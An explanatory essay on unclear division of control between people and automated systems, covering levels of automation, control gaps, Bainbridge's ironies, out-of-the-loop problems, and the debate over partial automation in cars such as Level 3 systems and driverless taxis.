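# Unclear control between humans and machines: failures in the middle ground of automation

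## How control is divided between people and machines

In partial automation, a machine does much of a task, but a person must watch it or step in. Airliners, power stations and many new cars work this way. So do AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer while their users watch. Sometimes the person and the machine divide the task so loosely that neither clearly controls it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have argued for decades about what to do when this happens.

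### Control as a loop

Control is the ability to perceive a process, compare it with a goal and act to change it in time. In a thermostat, for example, a sensor reads the room's temperature, the device compares the reading with the setting, and a switch turns the heating on or off. The cycle then repeats. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe the same loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention, and trace versions of it through engineering, military doctrine and management theory. They add that the loop needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the process. A thermostat cannot control a room's temperature if the heater is too weak for the winter.

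Each part of control can fail while the others work. A driver reading a phone can steer but isn't watching the road, and a passenger may see a danger but have no brake pedal. The response must also come in time. A driver who sees an obstacle, judges it correctly and brakes a second too late has completed every step without controlling the outcome.

Chin and colleagues also point out that, with AI, a person can lose control without anything else gaining it. The same is true of much older machines.

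### Supervising, trading and sharing

In supervision, the machine controls the task while the person watches, adjusts it now and then, and intervenes if something goes wrong. An example is a car that steers and sets its own speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road. In traded control, human and machine take turns controlling the task. With cruise control, the driver hands over control of speed by pressing a button and takes it back by touching the brake. In shared control, human and machine act on the same task at the same time. Some lane-keeping systems, for example, apply a light torque to the steering wheel while the driver steers.

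The distinction between trading and sharing control goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Supervision is part of traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes traded control as an arrangement in which the operator delegates a task, supervises the machine while it does the task, and occasionally resumes manual control. The paper also applies the distinction to each task separately. If a car applies guiding torque to the steering wheel while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead, the driver is sharing control of the steering and trading control of the speed.

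Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, includes what he calls partitioning, where the driver steers and the car controls the speed. De Winter and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which both parties must work on one task that either could, in the right conditions, do alone. This excludes a warning light, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. It also excludes the fast computer stabilisation that keeps some military aircraft in the air, because no pilot could do it. The narrower definition is more useful here because advocates of sharing want the person to work on the same task as the machine, and a driver who only steers gets no practice at judging distance.

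### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, from full human control to full machine control. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant it to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never offered it as a design guide. The division of control becomes delicate in the middle of the scale. In Inagaki's reproduction of a simplified version, the computer suggests one action at level 4, carries it out if the person approves at level 5, and carries it out at level 6 unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. Inagaki draws the line of human authority between levels 5 and 6 because the computer needs the person's consent to act up to level 5, but not from level 6 onwards.

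A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assigned separate levels to acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The collision-avoidance system in airliners, one of Inagaki's examples, tracks nearby traffic, works out an escape and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard an instruction they are sure is wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Researchers disagree about whether a system's level of automation predicts how its operators will perform, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it does.

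Cars have a separate scale, from the engineering association SAE International, and three of its levels matter most for the division of control:

- At Level 2 the car steers and sets speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. This is supervision.
- At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. A takeover is the passage of control from machine to human, whichever of them starts it. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment when it is too late to avoid harm.
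- At Level 4 the car needs nobody to take over, as long as it stays within the roads and conditions its makers designed it for. It has a fallback of its own, a way of reaching a safe state such as stopping at the roadside.

De Winter and colleagues class Level 3 as traded control. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 reverses the driver's instructions, even though the improvement in the machine looks modest. The driver, who must never look away at Level 2, may do so at Level 3 but must be ready to take back control.

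### When belief and fact differ

In traded control, the machine acts if it has the task, and the operator acts if they believe the task is theirs. The operator is usually right about who has the task, so exactly one of them acts. When the operator is wrong, either both act or neither does.

| | The operator has the task | The machine has the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator believes: "I have it"** | The operator acts. Ordinary manual control. | Both act. Control conflict, if they pull in different directions. |
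| **The operator believes: "The machine has it"** | Neither acts. Control gap. | The machine acts. Ordinary automatic control. |

Inagaki describes a control gap in adaptive cruise control. A car is following vehicle A at a set distance when vehicle C cuts in between them. The driver assumes that the sensors have detected C and waits for the car to slow down, but the sensors have missed C and the system is still keeping its distance from A. The driver is now responsible by default for slowing down for C but does not know it, so nobody brakes. Inagaki proposes that designers list every pairing of the vehicle the system is actually following with the one the driver thinks it is following, then look for ways each pairing could lead to a collision. The list includes cases where the system has lost its target on a sharp bend and is following nothing. It also includes a case where the driver and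 the system both correctly identify C as the vehicle to follow, but C has cut in so abruptly and so close that the car may still hit it because there is no time left to act.

In a control conflict, the opposite failure, the operator and machine both act on the task but work against each other, and each may treat the other's input as a disturbance to overcome. The table covers conflicts that come from misunderstanding, but a person can also work against the machine knowingly. In the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, which Inagaki cites, the pilot knew that the autopilot was set to climb away but had not cancelled the setting, and pushed against it to land. Shared control always carries the risk of conflict, since both parties are supposed to be acting.

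An operator's false beliefs about a machine are usually about its mode, the state that determines what the machine does by itself and how it responds to the operator. An operator who is wrong about the mode is in mode confusion. De Winter and colleagues note that such errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and when it can change mode without a command.

A machine's information about people can also be wrong. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, working on robots at NASA's Johnson Space Center, found that traded control was often awkward when the person handed control back to the robot. The robot had no information about what the person had moved or finished in the meantime, so its next actions could be dangerous. The table therefore needs a second version, with the machine's data about the operator in place of the operator's belief about the machine.

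Sometimes nobody has settled whether a person or the machine is responsible for a task. Inagaki describes two common ways of dividing work that can lead to this. Designers may automate everything they can and leave people the rest, or they may automate whatever is cheaper to automate. Neither method takes the operator's point of view into account, and operators may reasonably ask whether a given function is their responsibility or the machine's. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, compared the result with a human team in which nobody has clearly allocated responsibility. She also quoted an older observation that people let the computer do most of the work when the load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. In such an arrangement, the division of labour shifts with the operator's workload and nobody has written it down. Better displays cannot solve this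 problem, because there is no settled division of responsibility for them to show.

Loose division of control does harm in three ways. The person and the machine together may perform worse than one of them would alone, operators may be unsure who is doing what, and people may be unable to regain control when they need it. Gaps and conflicts partly explain poor joint performance and confusion about roles, but they do not explain why a person who knows that control has come back might still be unable to use it.

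### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who see operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but have to leave them the tasks that cannot be automated. Operators therefore end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. These tasks nearly always include monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

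Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one setting to another with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard to act and when, so a veteran who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a novice. Such an operator has to wait for feedback after each move and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Having to fix earlier corrections adds to the work. Because the plant is probably already misbehaving when the operator takes over, the task calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but the operator is likely to be out of practice and busier.

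It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves in general and of what the plant is doing right now. People build up the general knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and the less they use it, the less well they recall it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have the chance to acquire. To learn the current state of the plant, manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift, but someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time to do this.

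Bainbridge argued that monitoring is close to impossible, although it looks like the easier duty. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The owners also installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control makes even that harder, because it compensates for a developing fault and so hides the trend until the fault is beyond correction.

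She recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator training where that was impossible, and automatic shutdown where stopping was simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all. Perhaps the sharpest irony she described is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

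This argument rests on plant experience and a modest number of studies, and some parts have more support than others. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation itself erodes skill, partly because a proper test would require some people to give up automation for a long period while others kept using it. General research on forgetting suggests that people retain continuous skills such as steering rather well and lose step-by-step procedures sooner. In a 1958 experiment that De Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to hold a model aeroplane level and on target, then returned to the task one to two years later. In the first fifteen minutes, they did worse than they had at the end of their practice. That loss may not matter much in a plant where an operator has an hour to recover, but it could matter in a car, where any takeover is far shorter than fifteen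 minutes.

### Out of the loop

Human factors researchers describe operators as “out of the loop” when they have lost track of a process, or lost practice at it, because a machine has been running it. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) cites an early use of the phrase in a 1972 patent for aircraft control, which mentions leaving the controller out while the computer directs the planes. The paper also summarises experiments from the following decade, in which pilots outside the control loop were slower to notice a change in how the system responded to control, and recovered less well, than pilots who had been controlling it by hand.

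For driving, Merat and colleagues add a state between being in the loop and out of it. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. One who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these states as regions on a continuum. For example, force feedback through the steering wheel can keep a driver partly in the loop while the car steers. At Level 3, the driver only has to answer takeover requests and is therefore out of the loop by design, but Merat and colleagues suspect that in practice the driver may have to keep monitoring to be able to answer.

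Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies operators' awareness of their situation, argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less aware its overseers will be of what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. More automation can mean additional automated functions, higher levels of automation, or longer uninterrupted stretches of automatic running. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), out-of-the-loop problems arise from lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and people's lower engagement when the machine does more. A long run of faultless operation plausibly increases the trust and reduces the engagement.

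Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor catches nine failures in ten, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, so it fails once in 1,000 hours. But the supervisor now rarely sees a failure and catches only one in ten. A failure gets through about every 1,100 hours, and nearly all of the improvement is lost. If the machine were a thousand times as reliable, the supervisor's lapses would hardly matter. The conundrum therefore makes the supervisor a poor safeguard against the failures that remain, but it does not make reliable machines more dangerous overall. The problem is worst when a machine is reliable enough that people become less watchful but still fails too often to run without them.

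According to the National Academies, intermediate levels of automation leave people more aware than full automation does, but the gain is generally too small to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Three positions

One response to unclear control is to skip partial automation and leave the person in control until the machine can do the whole task and provide its own fallback. The psychologist Donald Norman's warnings about partial automation point toward this approach. Another is to hand over all control at a marked moment, so that it is clear who has it. The third is to share control continuously, so that the person keeps acting on the task and never has to return to it.

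All three camps accept most of what Bainbridge described. They disagree about whether a person and a machine together do worse than either alone, whether operators can always know who is doing what, whether someone who has been away from a task can take it back in time and do it well, and whether any design can keep a supervisor attentive for hours when almost nothing happens. Nearly all the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and cars, and it is unclear how far it applies to people overseeing AI agents.

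## The case for skipping partial automation

Supporters of skipping partial automation think designers should assign each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. They do not object to automation itself, and many of them, including Norman, look forward to fully self-driving cars.

### Less intelligent, or more

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that the automatic equipment of the day had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. He concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

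One of his cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power from its outer right engine in 1985. The loss would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for it until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

Bainbridge had already pointed out that good automatic control hides a developing fault. Norman used a thought experiment to explain why. One captain hands the aircraft to the autopilot, and another hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying, but the first officer would probably remark after a while that the plane kept needing more correction, and the captain would start looking for a reason. The autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Norman therefore attributed the problem to missing feedback,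 which automation causes only by not reporting what it does.

Autopilots of this kind physically turn the pilots' control wheel, which gives the crew a visible sign of what the autopilot is doing, but this does not help much. During a fuel leak described in a 1987 incident report, the autopilot held the plane level as one wing grew lighter, and the captain noticed the tilted wheel only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer also failed to notice the tilted wheel, although he had read the report on the original incident.

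Norman also describes a 1979 crash that involved no automation. A commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod because its captain had become incapacitated and the first officer had not realised. The captain rarely answered callouts anyway, so his silence seemed normal. Norman uses the case to show that automation is not the underlying problem. It also weakens his thought experiment a little, because it shows that a human partner can be as uninformative as an autopilot. In a United Airlines simulator study that he cites, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

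People who want to skip partial automation often cite Norman's "less or more", but he thought the middle ground could be fixed. He wanted machines that gave continual, unobtrusive feedback, but admitted that nobody knew how to build them. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for one known problem, such as growing pressure on the control wheel. It is much harder to build a machine that detects unforeseen anomalies and reports them without constant alerts. In 1989, the practical options were therefore to remove automation or wait for something better. Conversational software has since removed part of the obstacle, but it is less clear whether it can select the one correction in a thousand that the crew should hear about.

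In a 2014 keynote, *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman applied the argument to cars and said the danger lay in partial automation. A pilot at cruising height may have several minutes to sort out a problem, while a driver has only a second or two, in which a car at 60 miles per hour covers 90 to 180 feet. Many pilots also train in simulators every six months, whereas drivers seldom train again after passing the test. Norman's remedy was collaboration, in which the person would keep deciding where to go and how fast, and the machine would do the precise steering and braking. That is closer to sharing control than to skipping partial automation. Elsewhere he has written that near automation is more dangerous than either full or partial automation, which puts the greatest danger close to full automation and leaves the lower levels fairly safe.

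### The cliff edge

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, turned Norman's advice into a rule for designers, which they call the "cliff-edge" principle. As technology improves, the person's share of the task should stay the same and then drop to zero all at once, rather than shrink gradually.

1. Some tasks, such as driving, need conscious control, and present machines can do most of such a task but not all of it.
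2. Designers therefore keep a person on hand for whatever is left, including failures.
3. By the time the machine fails, that person has come to rely on it and, as Bainbridge argued, is out of practice.
4. People perform better when they stay in active control, and so does the system as a whole.

Designers should therefore hold back automation until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability. In the meantime, they should use the same sensors and processors to support the person doing the task.

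Most of this is Bainbridge's argument with a stronger conclusion. That conclusion depends most on the last premise, which has the least evidence. Research on vigilance shows that people are poor supervisors, but not that a machine with a poor supervisor does worse than an attentive driver, let alone an ordinary one. The machine may be good enough to make up the difference. On this point, Young and Stanton briefly review the literature but report no new measurements of how well the driver and machine perform together.

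The premises also do not justify demanding perfect reliability. A car that drives better than people do and can bring itself to a safe stop will still crash sometimes, but nobody has to supervise it or take over, so the problems in premises 2 and 3 do not arise. The argument supports only a requirement that no person serve as the fallback, and a machine can meet that requirement while still being far from perfect.

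Young and Stanton present the principle as an emerging consensus in human factors. They list de Winter and colleagues as supporters, but that paper is a debate about shared and traded control, and shared control is itself a middle ground between manual and automated control. Researchers probably agree more widely that partial automation causes problems than that it should be skipped.

### The same radar, used differently

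Young and Stanton use adaptive cruise control as a worked example. It was originally justified partly by the fact that more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. Young and Stanton infer from this that drivers have trouble perceiving relative speed when they follow another car. The industry responded by letting the car control the gap. Young and Stanton would first ask whether something simpler might work, such as giving drivers clearer visual cues on the back of the vehicle ahead. The extra brake light mounted high in the centre already does this with some success.

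If the problem calls for sensors, Young and Stanton would have them inform the driver. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 50 metres behind another travelling at 20. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the cars will collide in five seconds if neither changes speed. People, especially inexperienced drivers, find this time to collision hard to estimate. Radar measures the gap and the closing speed directly. Adaptive cruise control uses these measurements to brake the car, whereas Young and Stanton's version would show the driver the time to collision or sound a warning, and the driver would brake.

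If the system only warns the driver, the driver never gives up control of the speed and has nothing to take back if the radar fails. This largely removes Inagaki's control gap, though a driver who has come to depend on the warning may still wait for it when the radar has failed.

Better information can also change how people drive. Stanton had cautioned in earlier work that drivers with a vision-enhancement system might compensate for it and cancel the safety benefit. A display also helps only drivers who look at it, which limits its use if the driver is distracted by a phone.

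As an exception to this principle, Young and Stanton accept automating subtasks that need little or no conscious thought, or that call for a response beyond human ability. One of their examples is stability control, which brakes individual wheels within a fraction of a second when a car begins to skid. The driver has only one brake pedal and could not do this, so nobody expects the driver to take over. They also accept safety systems that stay in the background until needed and don't interfere with the person's task. Automatic emergency braking seems to qualify. Even a washing machine follows the principle, since its owner can leave it to run unattended.

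The exception shows that the principle depends much more on who has to step in than on how much of the work the machine does. It also gives designers some room to argue about what counts as a whole task. Motorway driving is only part of driving, but a car that can do all of the motorway driving, and can stop safely at the end if nobody responds, needs no more supervision than a washing machine.

### Software that advises on decisions

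A similar argument applies to algorithmic tools that help people make decisions, such as software that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The official who receives the estimate is supposed to check it against their own judgement. But if the tool is usually right, the official tends to defer to it, so the quality of the decision depends mostly on the tool. On this argument, institutions should use such a tool for high-stakes decisions only where it is significantly better than a competent person, because deferring to it then does little harm.

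This standard is lower than Young and Stanton's perfect reliability, and easier to defend. It also lets an institution split a decision into parts. At a border, a machine might check passports while officers search luggage, and the officers would not have to watch the machine. Each automated part has to meet the standard separately, because a person who is busy with other work is even less likely to catch errors made by a machine that seems dependable.

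New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, designed a system along these lines in 2018. The software could accept a straightforward claim without staff approval, but it could not decline one. It passed incomplete, unusual or complex claims to staff. The corporation already accepted about 96 per cent of claims, so the software could clear much of the routine work. Its mistakes would cost the corporation money but would not deny an injured person cover.

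The argument still allows for tools that are plainly unreliable, because people do not trust them enough to stop thinking, and even a weak tool may draw on records that no official could read. The danger comes as the tool improves. At some point people start to rely on it before it is reliable enough to justify their trust, and there is no clear sign when this happens.

### Lives lost by waiting

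Human drivers kill many people, so holding back a safer machine means more deaths. Young and Stanton take this objection seriously and cite *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. Its models suggest that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

Norman also saw the strength of this argument. In a 2015 essay, *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers*, he wrote that he had changed his mind about automating cars slowly. Cars were filling up with screens and phones, laws against distraction did not work, and more than 30,000 people were dying on American roads each year. He argued that even if automated cars killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year, that would be a huge improvement. He still wanted controlled tests first to establish that automated cars were safer.

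Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may leave out the harm caused by poor cooperation between people and machines. They add that sensors can save lives by supporting drivers without taking over from them. The first reply is sound, but only for machines that need a supervisor. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers cause 100 deaths and a machine driving alone would cause 90. If the machine really can drive alone, waiting for a perfect one means more deaths every year. If it needs a supervisor, what matters is how many deaths the two would cause together. That might be 70 or 110, and finding out requires crash data from supervised driving, not just the machine's own record.

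The objection therefore refutes the demand for perfect reliability but not the rest of the principle. Someone can accept Kalra and Groves's estimate, release driverless cars as soon as they are modestly safer than human drivers, and still refuse to sell cars that a driver must supervise. Norman's essay is compatible with this position. He calls for automation sooner, but he also says it is impractical to require a driver to stay attentive and ready to take over.

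How much is lost by waiting for full automation also depends on how long the wait is. In 2023, Young and Stanton thought it would probably take several decades for technology to take over a task as complex as driving with no human fallback. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers within limited areas of a few American cities. Young and Stanton may still be right about driving on every road in all weather, but the wait for driverless cars in limited areas was much shorter than they expected.

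### Learning the task without doing part of it

A second difficulty is that a machine may never learn a whole task unless it first does part of it in public. Carmakers plan on this basis; Mercedes, for example, told WardsAuto that it would use its new Level 2 system to advance to Levels 3 and 4. The computer and sensors are designed to carry over, and the main additions for Level 3 would be duplicate systems for steering, braking and power. Sales of the intermediate product also help pay for the next one.

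A defender of skipping partial automation can answer that engineers need the data, but can collect it without having customers rely on the machine. A car can run its driving software silently while a person drives, and record where the two would have acted differently. Cars with Young and Stanton's informative displays would carry the same sensors. Companies can also use paid test drivers. General Motors, for instance, has driven pre-production vehicles more than five million miles on American roads in eight months (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

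This answer is only partly convincing. Running software silently doesn't show the consequences of its choices, such as how other drivers would respond when it pulls out. Sooner or later the software has to control a car in traffic, and a test driver who supervises it faces the same vigilance problem as a customer. A company can train test drivers, limit their shifts and put two of them in a car, but it can't do any of this with the public. Some partial automation is therefore probably unavoidable in development, but the need for a test programme doesn't justify selling partial automation to millions of people.

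### The people behind driverless cars

The third objection is that full automation may just move the person somewhere else. Driverless taxi services employ remote staff. In an interview with Dickmann (2026), Georges Massing of Mercedes listed running control centres among the skills that fleet operators bring to the business. At Waymo, the largest American operator, remote staff give advice when a car meets something confusing, such as a blocked lane, and requests help, but the car still does the driving.

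A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for an answer. The company suspended its service during the disruption.

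A backlog can grow quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose, for example, that each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer. That keeps about 17 people busy, so a company with 25 staff has a comfortable margin. But if all 1,000 cars send a request within the same few minutes, the 25 staff need 40 minutes to answer them, even if no more requests arrive. Ordinary cars do not create this kind of backlog, because each has its own driver.

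Supporters of skipping partial automation can fairly reply that remote staff have a different job from someone supervising a Level 2 car. They do not have to notice a failure that no one has pointed out, or seize the wheel within seconds, because the car identifies its own difficulty, stops and waits. Delays in San Francisco blocked streets, but a similar delay at motorway speed could kill people. A stopped car can still do harm, however, if it blocks a fire engine. These services have removed the need for an urgent takeover, which is the most dangerous form of dependence on a person, but they are not fully automated in the strict sense, because the cars still need someone on call to help them finish some journeys.

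### What carmakers did in 2026

Carmakers have recently been retreating from part of the middle ground, though this doesn't necessarily support the principle. BMW and Mercedes, the two companies that had been selling Level 3 cars in Germany, both dropped the option from new versions of their flagship saloons in 2026.

electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* describes what BMW gave up. The system cost buyers €6,000, needed expensive laser sensors, and worked only on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour, which in practice meant traffic jams. BMW's newer Level 2 system, priced at €1,450 in the iX3, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 kilometres per hour as long as they keep watching the road. BMW's stated reasons, as reported in heise's *Autonomous Driving*, were limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. The Mercedes system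 reached 95 kilometres per hour in Germany, but in the United States it was limited to 40 miles per hour and to California and Nevada. Mercedes, too, is expanding Level 2. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, reports that its hands-free system will work at up to 85 miles per hour on approved American roads.

S&P Global (2026) adds legal liability to the reasons. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, but the driver remains responsible at Level 2. A company can therefore sell many of the same features at Level 2 with cheaper hardware and less legal risk.

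None of these reasons concerns drivers who fail to take over in time. The companies also went against the principle by replacing a system that let the driver look away with one that does more of the driving, at higher speeds, but needs the driver's constant supervision. This is very close to what Norman warns against, as do Young and Stanton, and liability rules seem to give companies an incentive to do it.

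The retreat from Level 3 is also incomplete. In June, Massing told Dickmann that Mercedes was not giving up on Level 3 and would release a version for speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour within a few years. By November the company's message had apparently changed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that, according to its technology chief, Mercedes planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. Volkswagen, by contrast, plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*.

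General Motors comes closest to adopting the cliff-edge argument in public. It plans to launch a system that lets drivers look away on motorways, starting with a 2028 Cadillac. Earlier coverage called this Level 3, but the company's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejected the label in October 2026. Walford reports that Anderson thinks the numbered levels wrongly suggest a smooth progression, when there is a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that do not. He said GM intended to skip the gap. Yet the new system builds on Super Cruise, GM's existing Level 2 product, and early reports said a person would still have to take over for exit ramps and complicated city streets. Whether GM has skipped the gap depends on what the car does when it reaches the exit and the driver does not respond.

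## The case for handing over control whole, at a marked moment

Airline pilots announce a change of control aloud. One says "I have control", the other replies "You have control", and from then on only the first pilot flies. Supporters of traded control want people and machines to exchange control just as clearly. Unlike Young and Stanton, they would let a machine do part of a task and return the rest to a person, provided that exactly one party has control at any time and everyone knows when it changes.

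If a clear signal marks every change of control, the operator should never be wrong about who has the task, however often control changes. The gaps and conflicts that such mistakes cause should then disappear. On this view, the middle of the automation scale is dangerous because the boundaries between human and machine control are unclear, and designers can make them clear.

### Letting the machine act alone

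De Winter and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate, with Joost de Winter arguing for traded control in cars and David Abbink for shared control. De Winter based his case on how unreliable people are. Road crashes kill about 1.35 million people a year, often because of ordinary lapses such as distraction or a missed red light, while machines already keep a steadier following distance and a straighter line than drivers do. He argued that if a machine does a task better, passing its commands through the driver's hands only lets the driver's mistakes back in. He cited Sheridan's observation that operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants already keep their hands off the controls in critical situations.

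The third author, Petermeijer, pointed out that the share of crashes attributed to human error partly reflects a legal rule. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so nobody can blame a crash on a car that works as designed.

De Winter's best numbers come from a driving-simulator experiment on emergency steering, which Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues published in 2020. The car steered to avoid a pedestrian. In one condition it did so alone, with the steering wheel disconnected, and in others it applied strong or weak forces to a wheel that the driver was also turning. The researchers also made the automation fail, either by doing nothing or by steering into oncoming traffic. From the results, de Winter estimated what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into traffic in the rest:

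| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| The machine alone | 10 |
| Driver and machine, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and machine, weak guidance | 228 |

The machine alone crashes only when it is wrong, which is ten times in 1,000. Drivers who shared the steering could sometimes correct a bad manoeuvre, but they also spoiled many good ones. De Winter calculated that the machine alone would crash less often than the shared arrangement even if it were right only 75 per cent of the time.

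The estimate assumes an emergency is already under way, so it leaves out any crashes the machine might cause by swerving when there was nothing to avoid. It also covers only transfer to the machine, which is easier than transfer to a person because a machine is ready to take control at once and someone who has been reading is not. Abbink objected that emergency systems do not belong in the debate, because automatic braking may cut in less than a second before impact and nobody relies on it for ordinary driving. De Winter replied that Abbink was excluding the counterexamples by definition. The experiment shows that briefly giving the machine full control can prevent crashes, but it provides no evidence that a driver can safely take control back.

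The pilots' exchange of words is too slow for such emergencies, so somebody has to decide whether the machine may take control without asking. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability theory to argue that it sometimes should. The machine can still take over completely, at a clearly marked moment, but the person learns of the change only as it happens.

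De Winter also argued that serious crashes involving automation are rare, that investigators examine them closely, and that manufacturers can then remove the faults, as they do in aviation. He added that other factors contributed to the fatal crashes, such as a lorry driver who failed to give way. This last point is weak because any driver, human or machine, has to cope with other people's mistakes.

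Abbink accepted a large part of the case, writing that traded control is the best solution once carmakers are willing to take responsibility while the automation is active. He objects to trading control while the driver remains responsible throughout.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

A rule from Flemisch and colleagues, published in 2012, makes this objection more precise. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply it to systems that combine people and AI. Ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility:

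ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability covers skill, perception, tools and time. Authority is what a party is allowed to do, including whether it may change who has control. Responsibility is the duty a party has beforehand and the blame it may receive afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans can have, so the machine's share belongs to people such as its engineers and managers.

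A handover can be clear and still break the rule. Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) while its driver legally reads a book. The car detects a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead, sounds an alarm and switches itself off. Hard braking from that speed, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 56 metres. The driver therefore has about an eighth of a second to look up, understand the danger and start braking.

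The pedals and steering work, so the driver has full authority over the car. If whoever has control at impact is legally to blame, the driver also has full responsibility. But no driver could stop in time, so the driver's ability to avoid the crash is close to zero. If the car had kept control and braked at once, it could have stopped just in time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the position of such a driver. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

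Elish's cases include the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features that would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

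This case is less clear-cut than the lorry example. The safety driver was looking down before the crash, and an attentive driver might have prevented it. She bears some blame, but the people who left the car without working emergency brakes also had some control over the outcome, and none of them faced charges.

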